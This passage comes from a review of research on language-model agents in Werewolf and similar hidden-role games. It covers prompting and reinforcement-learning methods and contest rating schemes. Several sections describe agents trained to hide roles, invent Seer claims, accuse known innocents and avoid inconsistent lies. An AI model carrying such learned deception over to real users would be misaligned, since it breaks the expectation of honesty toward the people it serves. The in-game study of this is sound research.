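3. The model rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the agent should want to express each thought now. It considers relevance, naturalness, timing, usefulness as information, strategic value and risk.
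4. If another player has addressed the agent, it always speaks. If anyone may speak, a considered thought needs a rating of at least 4.0, and if somebody else should answer, at least 4.3. Should none qualify, the agent sometimes voices its quick reaction instead.

The risk criterion most directly helps the agent conceal its role. It lowers the rating of a thought that would contradict earlier statements, leak a secret or make the agent look suspicious. Applying this criterion requires the model to anticipate the other players' suspicions, but the model gives only one overall rating, so researchers can't check how accurate those expectations are. The criterion for useful information favours questions that help everyone infer roles, but no module estimates the roles themselves.

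In one game, a player who claimed to be the Seer declared George, a werewolf, guilty, but the group exiled her instead. During a silence the next day, the highest-rated of George's possible thoughts, at 4.4, was to ask Mio, a villager, to explain again why she had believed the Seer. When Mio asked for his own reasons, he replied that a result based on a single statement was weak evidence. He did not answer her question and kept the discussion on her reasoning.

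Some of the deception still comes from hand-written instructions. The agent in the possessed role has a guideline in its memory to pose as the Seer, and the program gives this guideline a weight of one million so that the search almost always retrieves it.

Ten people watched replays of 60 games, half with the new agent and half with a simpler one that spoke 30% of the time when any player could speak. They rated the new agent's games 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on six seven-point scales, including engagement and timing, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people thought the simpler agent's games seemed more natural, three chose the new agent's and three saw no difference.

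Viewers complained most often that the new agents ignored direct questions, even when an answer could have cleared them of suspicion. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to delay, because the new agent makes five model calls per trigger, compared with two for the simpler agent. Such delays could undo what a werewolf gains from choosing its words carefully, but the study didn't test this, since viewers rated the quality of the dialogue and not how suspicious anyone seemed. The two agents also differed in what they said, as well as in timing. Tanaka and colleagues suggest keeping the content fixed and changing only the timing. If the players rated one another, this would also show how much suspicion silence attracts.

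## Agents whose strategy is chosen or trained by reinforcement learning

The agents in the previous section leave the final choice of words to a language model or to rules that people wrote. With reinforcement learning, the agent plays many games, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Some researchers train a small network to pick among a language model's proposals, while others change the language model's weights.

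### Why a model's own choices are predictable

For *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2024), Xu, Yu and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the 2023 agent, had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. In every game the model correctly reasoned that it should choose each option with probability 1/3, but it still chose rock too often. An opponent could exploit this by always playing paper.

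On the first night the werewolves have no reason to prefer one victim to another, but an agent without reinforcement learning tended to kill player 0. A Doctor who always protected player 0 would often save the victim. When two players claimed to be the Seer, villagers played by the agent abstained from the vote with a probability of 69%, although at least one of the claims had to be false.

Predictable habits also make it harder to hide a role. If an agent keeps quiet on the first day mainly when it is a werewolf, villagers who have played against it before can treat its silence as evidence. A werewolf therefore has to vary its behaviour, and how often it should choose each action depends on what villagers do and expect.

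### Three candidate statements and a learned choice

Xu and colleagues used a seven-player game with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three villagers. Players may abstain from voting, and the moderator doesn't reveal the roles of dead players. Before each action, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It sorts what it has observed into facts, potential truths and potential deceptions. Votes and deaths are facts. Statements are potential truths only if the speaker's reliability is above 6 on a scale from 1 to 10.
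2. The language model guesses every player's role, cites evidence and gives its confidence from 5 (a pure guess) to 10 (certain). These guesses update the reliability scores. A suspected werewolf gets 11 minus the confidence, and a player whom the model places on the village side gets the confidence itself.
3. The model proposes three different actions. It writes candidate statements one at a time, and the prompt asks for something strategically different from those it has already written.
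4. A small network picks one of the three.

A player whose role the model calls uncertain gets a fixed reliability of 6, so the agent files that player's statements under potential deceptions.

One example in the paper has player 4 as a werewolf who thinks player 1 is probably the Seer. The model proposes these statements:

- **Claim:** player 4 is the Seer, has seen that player 1 is a werewolf, and wants the group to exile player 1.
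- **Diversion:** player 2 or player 3 might be a werewolf, and everyone should look at their behaviour.
- **Waiting:** player 4 would like to observe the discussion for now.

The claim could get the real Seer eliminated, but player 1 can contradict it. The diversion is safer and does less damage to player 1. Waiting commits player 4 to nothing, although silence may look suspicious.

The network converts the situation and each candidate into vectors and calculates a score *s* for how well each candidate fits the situation. In the standard form of this calculation, it picks candidate *i* with probability

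exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃)]

The paper doesn't report the scores for this example. If they were 1.0 for the claim, 2.0 for the diversion and 0.5 for waiting, the probabilities would be 23%, 63% and 14%. The agent chooses an action at random with these probabilities, so it won't always act the same way in the same position.

Suppose the network selects the claim, the group exiles player 1, and the werewolves win. The werewolves get 5 points for the exile and 100 for the win. Training then makes similar claims more likely in similar situations. If the group exiles player 4 instead, the werewolves lose 5 points, and they lose another 100 if they lose the game. Smaller rewards cover individual votes and successful night actions. Guessing roles correctly and avoiding suspicion are rewarded only through their effects on votes and wins.

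The network first imitates agents without reinforcement learning, then trains for 10 million steps. It controls four seats in every game, and the other three are filled by earlier versions of the network or by prompted characters, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser. This variety should prevent the network from learning only how to beat itself. An agent trained by pure self-play did 4 percentage points worse in each role. The language model, GPT-3.5, doesn't change during training.

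### What the learned choice adds

Xu and colleagues removed one component after another and had each reduced agent play against the full one:

| Agent | Wins on village side | Wins as werewolf |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full agent | 30% | 70% |
| Language model picks among the three candidates | 23% | 61% |
| Language model proposes a single action | 22% | 61% |
| Single action and no role guesses | 16% | 54% |

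The seven-player game is hard for the village, so a village win rate of 30% is better than it looks. If there were no special roles and players were exiled at random, the village would have to exile a werewolf on both of the first two days to win. The chance of that is 2/6 × 1/4, or about 8% (own arithmetic). Village-side agents that said nothing during discussions won 6% of games.

Proposing three candidates made almost no difference when the language model picked among them. The network added 7 points on the village side and 9 as werewolf. If each figure comes from 100 games, as in the paper's main tournament, these differences have standard errors of 6 to 7 points (own arithmetic). The tournament gives further support, because the full agent did best in both roles against all four rival agents, including an adapted version of the 2023 agent.

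In another test, the network chose only night actions and votes, while the language model wrote a single statement each time. This agent won 28% of games on the village side and 66% as werewolf, which were 2 and 4 points lower than the full agent's win rates. Xu and colleagues suggest that choosing statements carefully helps werewolves more because villagers can simply be honest. That makes sense, but the drops are too small to confirm it.

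In some games, the werewolf's private reasoning shows how inferring other players' suspicions can help it hide. One werewolf claimed to be the Seer because it was the last to speak and nobody else had claimed the role. Another voted against its partner because many players already suspected the partner. The paper doesn't report how often either tactic worked.

The agent won more often in both roles, but this doesn't show that it became better at both hiding and inferring. Training didn't change the language model that guesses the roles, so the network can only have improved how the agent uses those guesses. Xu and colleagues measured neither the accuracy of the guesses nor how suspicious the werewolves looked. A werewolf could win more often by hiding better or by choosing better victims at night.

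### Games with people

Xu and colleagues also recruited 160 people for two sets of games. A single person or agent played with six copies of the trained agent in one set and with six people in the other. The table gives the single player's win rates, each from 100 games.

| Single player | With six agents: village side | With six agents: werewolf | With six people: village side | With six people: werewolf |
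| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent without the learned choice | 25% | 61% | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 30% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
| Person | 28% | 67% | 38% | 66% |

The trained agent and the people were never more than 3 points apart. Xu and colleagues call this human-level performance, but the standard error of each difference is almost 7 points (own arithmetic). Participants only had to be adults who were fluent in English. The other six players also determine much of the result, so the test could easily miss a real difference in skill. The clearest gain is the trained agent's 13-point lead over the untrained one when playing as a werewolf among people.

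### Accidental disclosure and inconsistent lies

Xu and colleagues report that their werewolves still sometimes reveal their role by accident. The model has to reason privately as a werewolf and then speak as somebody else, and the private reasoning can slip into the public statement. The network makes this less likely because it can choose a candidate statement that doesn't give the role away, if there is one. Xu and colleagues suggest using separate calls to the model for the reasoning and the statement.

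Werewolves also contradict their earlier lies. One might claim to be the Doctor on the first day and then say on the second that it has no information from the night, though a real Doctor would know whom it had protected. A werewolf that claims a false role has to remember the details it invents and keep adding to them, while an honest villager can rely on the record of the game.

The paper gives no rates for either failure, so it is unclear how much training reduced them. Both failures show that hiding a role takes more than reading the other players well, since a werewolf that knows exactly who the Seer is and whom everyone suspects could still lose by saying the wrong thing.

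### Turning free speech into a smaller game

If all three candidates are bad, the network has nothing good to choose. To address this, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, also trained the language model. Their method, latent space policy optimization (LSPO), groups free speech into a small number of strategies, works out how often to use each one, and then tunes the model towards that solution. They ran three iterations with Llama-3-8B:

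1. The model plays 1,000 games against itself. It proposes three statements at every turn and uses one at random.
2. A program converts the statements into vectors and groups similar ones. In the first iteration there are three groups for werewolves and two for every other role. Each group counts as one strategy.
3. The program builds a simpler game in which players choose a group instead of a sentence. Night actions and votes stay the same. It looks for a good strategy in this game by counterfactual regret minimisation, a method known from poker programs.
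4. The model learns from pairs of better and worse statements, with the solution to the simpler game determining which is better.

Regret measures how much better the agent would have done with a particular strategy than with its current mix. The program keeps a running total for each strategy *a*:

*R*(new) = *R*(old) + value of always using *a* − value of the current mix

It then uses the strategies in proportion to their positive totals and drops those with negative ones.

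Suppose a werewolf can pose as a villager, claim to be the Seer or admit its role, and starts by doing each a third of the time. With made-up win rates of 60%, 66% and 15%, the mix wins 47%. The regrets are 13, 19 and −32, so the werewolf next poses as a villager 41% of the time, claims to be the Seer 59% of the time and never admits its role. By then the villagers trust Seer claims less, so the three strategies would win 58%, 50% and 10%. The new mix wins about 53%, the total regrets become 17.75, 15.75 and −75.25, and the werewolf reduces its Seer claims to 47%. It doesn't give them up, because villagers who never expected a false claim would be easy to fool.

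In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these mixes approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. The paper describes its result as near-optimal, but this is not guaranteed, because Werewolf has more than two players and the program estimates regret with neural networks and searches only a few moves ahead. The paper also describes statements with lower regret as better, although under its formula the agent should use a strategy more when its regret is high. This may be a mistake in the text and not in the training.

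In the first iteration, one of the three groups of werewolf statements consisted of accidental disclosures. This group later disappeared, and new groups contained invented Seer results and defences of an accused partner. This suggests that concealment improved, but the paper doesn't report how many individual disclosures remained. The range of strategies also grew partly because the program adds one group per role in each iteration.

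### What LSPO improved

Xu and colleagues had the agents from each iteration play 100 games per side against the final version. Before each vote, the agents also predicted the other players' roles.

| Measure | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Village side: accuracy on werewolves | 59% | 66% | 72% |
| Village side: accuracy on all roles | 60% | 67% | 73% |
| Village side: wins | 18% | 23% | 27% |
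| Werewolves: accuracy on the Seer | 61% | 68% | 73% |
| Werewolves: accuracy on the Doctor | 49% | 59% | 67% |
| Werewolves: wins | 54% | 63% | 73% |

These figures are better evidence of role inference than win rates alone. The opponents stayed the same, and the village side's accuracy rose for every role, so the agents weren't just calling more players werewolves. But all the village-side agents changed together, and later Seers accused the werewolves they had found and asked the villagers to vote as a group. A villager could therefore score higher by hearing the right answer from a Seer, without getting better at detecting werewolves.

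LSPO's effect on hiding is harder to assess. The werewolves' win rate had risen 19 points by the third iteration, but they also became better at finding the Seer and the Doctor, whom they want to kill, and this may explain some of the increase. Since every iteration's werewolves faced the same final villagers, Xu and colleagues could have measured hiding directly by reporting how accurately those villagers identified the werewolves. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the increase came from better hiding.

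LSPO's advantage over the 2024 agent is also uncertain. Against the same opponents, the 2024 agent won 25% of games on the village side and 69% as werewolf, only 2 and 4 percentage points less than LSPO. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tunes a model directly on desirable and unacceptable responses from games between different models, without solving a simpler game first.

### Rewarding correct role guesses

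*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for inferring roles rather than for winning. The agent can watch human players on video and answer through an animated avatar, but it uses only text against other agents. Its training data are 3,000 speaking turns from 500 games that Qwen2.5-72B played against itself.

For each turn, the model writes eight responses. A response contains private reasoning, guesses about other players' roles with the evidence for each, and a public statement. The reward depends on the guesses:

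- A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1 point.
- If a correct guess cites *n* pieces of evidence, each piece that the program can remove without changing the guess costs 1/*n* points.
- If removing an observation that the model didn't cite changes a correct guess, this costs 0.5 points.
- Formatting errors and repeated guesses about the same player cost 1 point each.

Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. The public statement earns nothing, however well it hides a werewolf's role.

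The evidence rule should discourage reasons that the model makes up after guessing, but it also penalises independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, even though their agreement should make a villager more confident. An agent might correctly identify player 3 as a werewolf and cite a suspicious vote and a contradiction. If removing the contradiction would change the guess but removing the vote would not, the reward is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If either piece would be enough by itself, removing one at a time never changes the guess, so the agent loses half a point for each and earns nothing.

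Zhang and colleagues tested CaM-Wolf and four other agents against ReAct agents. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-72B, and each win rate comes from 50 games.

| Agent | Wins on village side | Wins as werewolf | Roles predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 24% | 76% | 22.4% |
| ReCon | 28% | 80% | 25.8% |
| The 2024 agent of Xu and colleagues | 30% | 84% | 27.2% |
| LSPO | 34% | 82% | 27.6% |
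| CaM-Wolf | 52% | 88% | 32.6% |

By my calculation, CaM-Wolf's 28-point lead over ReAct on the village side is about three times its standard error. Its 12-point lead as werewolf is less certain, with a standard error of about 8 points. Against ReAct agents running on GPT-4o, CaM-Wolf won 38% of games on the village side and 82% as werewolf. The 2024 agent, itself running on GPT-4o, won 34% and 86%, so both agents averaged 60% across the two sides.

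Role predictions also improved but remained poor. The agents had to predict every other player's role after the second day's discussion. In this seven-player game, village-side agents who guessed that everyone else was an ordinary villager would be right 40% of the time on average before anyone died (own arithmetic). LSPO scored 27.6% here with a much larger model than the one that reached 73% in the original LSPO study, so the two tests can't have measured accuracy in the same way.

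CaM-Wolf's role inference and village play thus improved together, while its werewolves improved less, if at all. When Zhang and colleagues removed both penalties for unfaithful evidence, the village win rate against GPT-4o fell from 38% to 30%, but the werewolf win rate stayed at 82%. This is consistent with the reward mainly helping villagers, although the 8-point drop could be chance with only 50 games per setting.

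Zhang and colleagues also tested CaM-Wolf with 16 volunteers, in games of one person and four agents. The volunteers gave it 0.05 votes per game on average, compared with 0.08 for LSPO and 0.88 for ReAct. These figures don't measure concealment alone, because they combine games as werewolf with games on the village side. They are also inconsistent with the limit of one vote per person per game. If the five types of agent appeared equally often, the published averages would imply about 1.6 human votes per game (own arithmetic).

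### Training on wins in several games

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on three hidden-role games and tested them on three others. The training games were:

- Werewolves, with two werewolves, a Seer, a witch and two villagers
- Undercover, in which two of six players have a different secret word from the rest
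- Insider, in which one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess

The held-out games were Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. In Spyfall and Chameleon, one player has to hide that they don't know a secret location or word. In Resistance, two spies secretly sabotage missions.

The models were first trained to imitate 292 winning performances by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the model being trained then controlled one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The program played each starting position eight times and compared the results. Every turn the model took in a game received the same credit, much as in the 2023 agent's scoring of past games. The reward depended only on whether the model won or lost, apart from a penalty for unreadable actions.

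The model with 4 billion parameters improved as follows against Gemma-3-27B:

| Stage | Wins on the three training games | Wins on the three held-out games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement fine-tuning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

Imitation therefore accounts for almost half of the gain on the training games but hardly any on the held-out ones. The held-out result is also less stable. He et al. report the model after 180 updates, when it did best on those games, but it fell to 44.7% after 240. A repeat of the run reached only 38.1% after 180 updates. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training ended at 45.8% on average, which gives a more cautious estimate of the gain.

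Even so, every run improved on the training games. But in their study of reinforcement fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues found win-only training unstable in Werewolf. The imitation phase and the training setup may explain some of the difference.

He and colleagues split the results by side only for all six games combined. The majority side has to find the hidden players, who have to avoid discovery. The researchers also tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not encountered in training.

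| Side and opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority side, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement fine-tuning improved both sides' results against Gemma. Against the new opponent, it helped the majority side by 16 points but did not help the hidden side, probably because the hidden players had learnt what worked on Gemma in particular. Each figure comes from 360 games, which is enough to detect a gain as large as the 22 points seen against Gemma but could miss a gain of a few points.

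The majority side improved partly by coordinating better. In Werewolves, Seers announced their results more often, and all villagers voted the same way in 64% of rounds instead of 35%. In one game the Seer accused two players of trying to get Shirley exiled, and the other villagers, including Shirley, repeated this word for word. They voted out a werewolf, but three of the four villagers had shown no reasoning of their own.

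The held-out games are better evidence that role inference improved. In Spyfall and Chameleon, which have no Seer who could reveal the hidden player, the majority side voted for a hidden player 64% of the time after reinforcement fine-tuning, up from 47% after imitation. Random votes would do so between a quarter and a third of the time (own arithmetic). The ten lighter runs ended between 44% and 62%, so the size of this gain also varies a lot.

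Hidden players also changed how they deceived. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled their statements without knowing which training stage they came from. After reinforcement fine-tuning, hidden players accused somebody they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches, up from 22% after imitation. Statements of fact that they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. Accusations are safer because other players can't easily disprove them, whereas an invented fact can contradict the record. This shift could reduce the kind of inconsistent lies that Xu and colleagues observed in 2024, but it didn't help the hidden players win more often against Qwen3.8-27B.

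*SocialGym* (2026), which describes the collection these games come from, shows how much a werewolf's results can depend on the opponent. As a werewolf, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games against other models but only 37% against villagers also played by GPT-5-mini.

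## Contests between models and how they rate each role

A werewolf's results depend heavily on its opponents, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows which models were the other players. Contests address this by having many models play each other under the same rules. The organisers still have to work out how much one model in one role contributed to each result.

### Why one player's skill is hard to measure

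Players win or lose Werewolf as a team, so a villager who reasons badly still wins when the Seer finds both werewolves and everyone believes the Seer. Roles also differ in difficulty. If the rules favour the village, a model that happens to get few werewolf roles will look better than an equally good model that gets many.

A single player in an eight-player game has little effect on the outcome. Suppose that replacing an average villager with an excellent one raises the village's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Researchers would need about 5,000 games with each villager for that gap to be twice its standard error (own arithmetic).

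One solution is to have a single model play a whole side. Detecting differences between models then takes fewer games, but the village-side result combines the Seer, the Doctor and the villagers. It also depends on how well a model plays with copies of itself. The alternative is to mix models within each game and play thousands of games. *Werewolf Arena* and Foaster's benchmark use whole sides, while Game Arena mixes models.

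### Werewolf Arena and bidding to speak

*Werewolf Arena* dates from 2024, and its models are long obsolete. Its main innovation was having players bid for the right to speak. Before each turn, every player bids from 0 (would rather listen) to 3 (absolutely urgent), or 4 if someone has addressed them directly. The highest bidder speaks, and players the previous speaker mentioned are more likely to win ties. Players who had just been mentioned bid 4 about 40% of the time.

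Three Gemini models played each other, and so did three GPT models. Each pair played ten games, with each model playing five on each side. The best model from each family, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, then played ten games against each other. Gemini did better, especially on the village side. Ten games is a very small sample, as *Werewolf Arena* acknowledges. If two models were evenly matched, a given one would win seven or more of ten games 17% of the time (own arithmetic).

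The evidence that the rules were balanced is similarly weak. When one model played all the seats, each side won 40–60% of the games for every model except GPT-3.5. Each model played five such games, so 40–60% means the village won two or three. If the village's true win rate were only 25%, it would still win two or three games out of five about 35% of the time (own arithmetic).

*Werewolf Arena* suggests that Gemini's villagers benefited from GPT-4's talkative werewolves, who spoke 3.13 times per round compared with 1.75 for Gemini's. It also reports that GPT-4's villagers spoke more than Gemini's, 6.25 times compared with 4.86. But debates were limited to eight turns, and the two sides' turns add up to eight in both line-ups, so a side spoke more whenever its opponent spoke less. The villager figures are therefore not separate evidence that GPT-4 talks more.

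The study also counted how often the village exiled a werewolf whom the Seer had exposed, which measures the Seer's social influence rather than role inference. Judging from the published percentages, this happened in 10 of 11 cases for GPT-4o and 6 of 11 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Foaster's paired matches and Elo ratings

In 2025 Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, ran a contest between seven models and later added others. Its games have six players: two werewolves, a seer, a witch and two ordinary villagers. Each day has three rounds of discussion, in which players may attack, defend, analyse or pass.

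Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes. Foaster added the election because players otherwise have almost no information early in the game. Candidates have to explain why they want the job, and everyone can see who voted for whom.

Each pair of models played ten games, five with each model as the werewolves. The original contest therefore had 210 games, with 30 per model on each side (own arithmetic). Foaster gives every model an overall Elo rating, one as werewolf and one on the village side. It doesn't publish its formula, but in the usual one a player rated *R* who meets an opponent rated *Q* has an expected score of

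*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Q* − *R*)/400))

After a game, a model's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is the expected score, and *K* sets how much one game can change the rating. An expected win changes the rating less than a surprising one. With separate ratings for the two sides, a game between model X's werewolves and model Y's village would change X's werewolf rating and Y's village rating.

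GPT-5 came first overall and in both roles, and GPT-OSS-120B came last. As a werewolf, GPT-5 scored 1,508, 266 points more than the next-best model. On the usual rating scale, this means GPT-5's odds of beating a given village are 4.6 times those of the next-best model (own arithmetic). The size of the lead is uncertain with so few games, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

Foaster also reports how often the village exiled an innocent player when a model played the werewolves. For GPT-5 this was about 93% on both the first and second days. Foaster treats the figure as a measure of successful manipulation, but random voting would exile an innocent player on the first day in 60% of games if someone had died overnight, and in 67% if no one had (own arithmetic). Only GPT-5's werewolves clearly steered the first vote away from themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60% on the first day is no better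 than chance, and the other five models' 14–53% is worse.

The mayoral election may have contributed to GPT-5's lead. Its werewolves routinely ran, promising equal speaking time and a public record of everyone's reasons, and usually won. They could then break ties and set the terms of the debate, which they couldn't have done under Game Arena's rules.

A model can also do worse when its partner is a copy of itself. In one game, two werewolves played by GPT-OSS-120B defended themselves with nearly the same argument about the witch, and a villager took this as an admission that they were partners. Either werewolf might have hidden better with a different model as its partner.

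### Testing Game Arena's rules

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published their technical report on Game Arena in September 2026. Before the contest, they tested four sets of rules by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games per set. They wanted to stop a simple strategy in which the Seer announced its role immediately and the Doctor protected the Seer every night, which left the werewolves with little to do.

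| Speaking and voting order | After a tied vote | Doctor may protect itself | Doctor may repeat a choice | Village wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random first player | Random victim | yes | yes | 73.4% |
| Random first player | Random victim | no | yes | 72.4% |
| Fixed | Nobody leaves | no | yes | 60.6% |
| Rotating | Nobody leaves | no | no | 56.7% |

The final rules are less favourable to the village, but probably not mainly because they stop the Seer and Doctor's strategy. The largest drop, of 11.8 points, came while the Doctor could still protect the Seer every night. The researchers had changed both the order of play and the treatment of ties, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. A likely reason for the drop is that tied votes now let werewolves escape exile.

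The last change, which included a ban on protecting the same player twice in a row, lowered the village's win rate by 3.9 points. That difference has a standard error of about 3 points (own arithmetic), and the rotating order may explain part of it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that the balance could differ for other models.

### Rating a model in each role

The contest had 31,472 games among eight models. If the models played the Seer equally often, each did so in about 3,900 games, and its win rate in that role has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points (own calculation). That is precise enough to detect differences of a few points, which would not have been detectable in the two earlier contests.

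The rating starts with each model's win rate in each role:

*v*(model, role) = games won in that role / games played in that role

Simply averaging these win rates would give equal weight to a role that separates strong models from weak ones and to a role in which all of them do about equally well. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead let the weights come out of an imaginary game with three players. Contestants A and B each choose a model, *a* and *b*, and a role player chooses the role *r*. Their payoffs are

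- *u*(A) = *v*(*a*, *r*) − *v*(*b*, *r*)
- *u*(B) = −*u*(A)
- *u*(role player) = |*u*(A)|

A and B therefore look for the model that wins more often in the chosen role, while the role player looks for roles in which the two models differ. Both models are compared in the same role, so it doesn't matter whether werewolves generally win more often than villagers.

The solution is a correlated equilibrium. Imagine a referee who draws a role and two models from a known probability distribution *p*, then tells each of the three players privately which choice to make. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can expect to gain by disobeying. For contestant A, this means that for every recommended model *a* and every alternative *a*′,

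Σ *p*(*r*, *a*, *b*) × [*v*(*a*′, *r*) − *v*(*a*, *r*)] ≤ 0

where the sum runs over all roles *r* and all opposing models *b*. Similar conditions hold for B and the role player.

Many distributions can meet these conditions, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which spreads the probability as widely over models and roles as the conditions allow. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues avoid the more familiar Nash equilibrium because it might put all the probability on one role, whose measured win rates could be inaccurate by chance.

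A model's rating is then its average lead over the opposing models and roles in the equilibrium:

rating(*m*) = Σ *p*(*r*, *b*) × [*v*(*m*, *r*) − *v*(*b*, *r*)]

A model's role-specific rating is the part of the sum that comes from one role. It depends on both how well the model plays that role and the role's weight in the equilibrium, so a small value can mean either that the model is average in the role or that the role has little weight.

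### An example with two models and two roles

Suppose that model X wins 55% of its games as a werewolf and 60% as the Seer, while model Y wins 45% and 64%. X leads by 10 points as a werewolf and Y leads by 4 as the Seer. Without any adjustment for noise, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium is as follows (own arithmetic):

| Role | A's model | B's model | A's lead | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
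| Werewolf | X | X | 0 | 20.0% |
| Werewolf | X | Y | +10 | 9.7% |
| Werewolf | Y | X | −10 | 9.7% |
| Werewolf | Y | Y | 0 | 4.7% |
| Seer | X | X | 0 | 20.0% |
| Seer | Y | Y | 0 | 35.9% |

The role player never has a reason to disobey the referee. If the referee recommends the Seer, the contestants have chosen the same model, so the difference is zero in either role. If the referee recommends the werewolf, switching to the Seer could only make the difference smaller.

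If the referee tells A to choose Y, there is a 71% chance that the role is the Seer and a 29% chance that it is the werewolf. By switching to X, A would lose 4 points if the role is the Seer and gain 10 if it is the werewolf, which cancels out on average. If the referee tells A to choose X, the werewolf role is more likely, and A would lose about 4 points on average by switching to Y. The same holds for B.

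To rate X, we only need the cases in which B has chosen Y, since X has no lead over itself. B has Y in the werewolf role 14.4% of the time and in the Seer role 35.9% of the time:

- X: 14.4% × 10 − 35.9% × 4 = 0.0 points
- Y: 29.7% × (−10) + 20.0% × 4 = −2.2 points

Y's rating consists of −3.0 points as a werewolf and +0.8 as the Seer. X ranks higher overall because its lead as a werewolf is larger than Y's lead as the Seer.

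The example also shows why the best models have ratings around zero. If a model had a positive rating in an exact equilibrium, contestants would gain by always choosing it, so the distribution wouldn't be an equilibrium. A rating therefore measures how far a model falls short of the strongest mix of models in the contest, and adding new models can change every model's rating.

The actual method also adjusts for noise. Before solving the game, it replaces each lead with the probability that one model's win rate is higher than the other's, treating both win rates as uncertain. The technical report gives √(*v*(1 − *v*)) as the measure of uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of a single game and doesn't shrink as models play more games. If the method uses this formula as written, the probability that X's true werewolf win rate is higher than Y's would be only 56%, even after thousands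 of games. If it uses the standard error of the win rate instead, the probability would be practically 100% (own arithmetic). It isn't clear which version produced the published ratings.

### Game Arena's ratings

| Model | Equilibrium rating | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% |
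| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% |

Less than 7 percentage points separate the first model from the last. Even a gap this small can reflect a considerable difference in skill, because each rating measures what one player contributes to an eight-player game. The order within the groups is less certain, because the intervals of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap almost completely, as do those of the two Grok models.

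Gemini 3 Pro's rating is slightly positive, which would be impossible at an exact equilibrium. The noise adjustment or an approximate solution may explain this. The rating's interval is narrow partly because the method keeps the best model close to zero however the games turn out. The report describes Gemini 3 Flash's contributions as positive on both sides, but they can't all be positive if the model's total is −0.36%.

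Ordinary Elo ratings, which run from 151 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 0 for GPT-5 mini, put the eight models in the same order as the equilibrium rating. So does Copeland's method, which counts how many other models each model beats head to head. Luck in the assignment of roles mostly averages out over so many games. The equilibrium rating mainly helps show which roles a model's strength comes from.

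The number of games matters more, because small samples can produce cycles in which model X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no such cycles in their full data, but about two on average in each sample of 1,000 games. Foaster highlights cycles in its own results, but with five games per line-up, chance alone could produce many of them.

Google runs Game Arena, and its own models came first and second. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) had already reported the same top two on a January leaderboard. The organisers also used Gemini 3 Pro to balance the rules, which might have favoured its style of play, though there is no direct evidence that it did. They have published the code and the games, so others can check the results.

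Newer models have since joined the live leaderboard. In April 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.4 had taken first place with a rating of about 0.08%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at −0.38%. GPT-5.4's rating is close to the 0.10% that Gemini 3 Pro got in the technical report, but the two models may not be equally strong, because the ratings come from different sets of opponents.

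### Replacing one teammate with another

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also wanted to know which models make good teammates. They first ranked pairs of models by how often both members of one pair won while both members of another lost. This did not clearly separate many of the 28 pairs, and the researchers suspected missing data, since 368 of the 756 possible comparisons were empty. But 336 of these involve two pairs with a model in common, which the method excludes by definition, so missing data can account for only 32 of the empty comparisons (own arithmetic) and explain much less of the uncertainty than the total suggests.

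They then developed a substitution index. A coalition *C* consists of all the models that play the same role in a game, such as the two werewolves, and *V*(*C*) is the share of games that this coalition wins. The index compares the coalitions that contain model *a* with the same coalitions after *b* has taken its place:

*S*(*a*, *b*) = average of [*V*(*C*) − *V*(*C* with *b* instead of *a*)]

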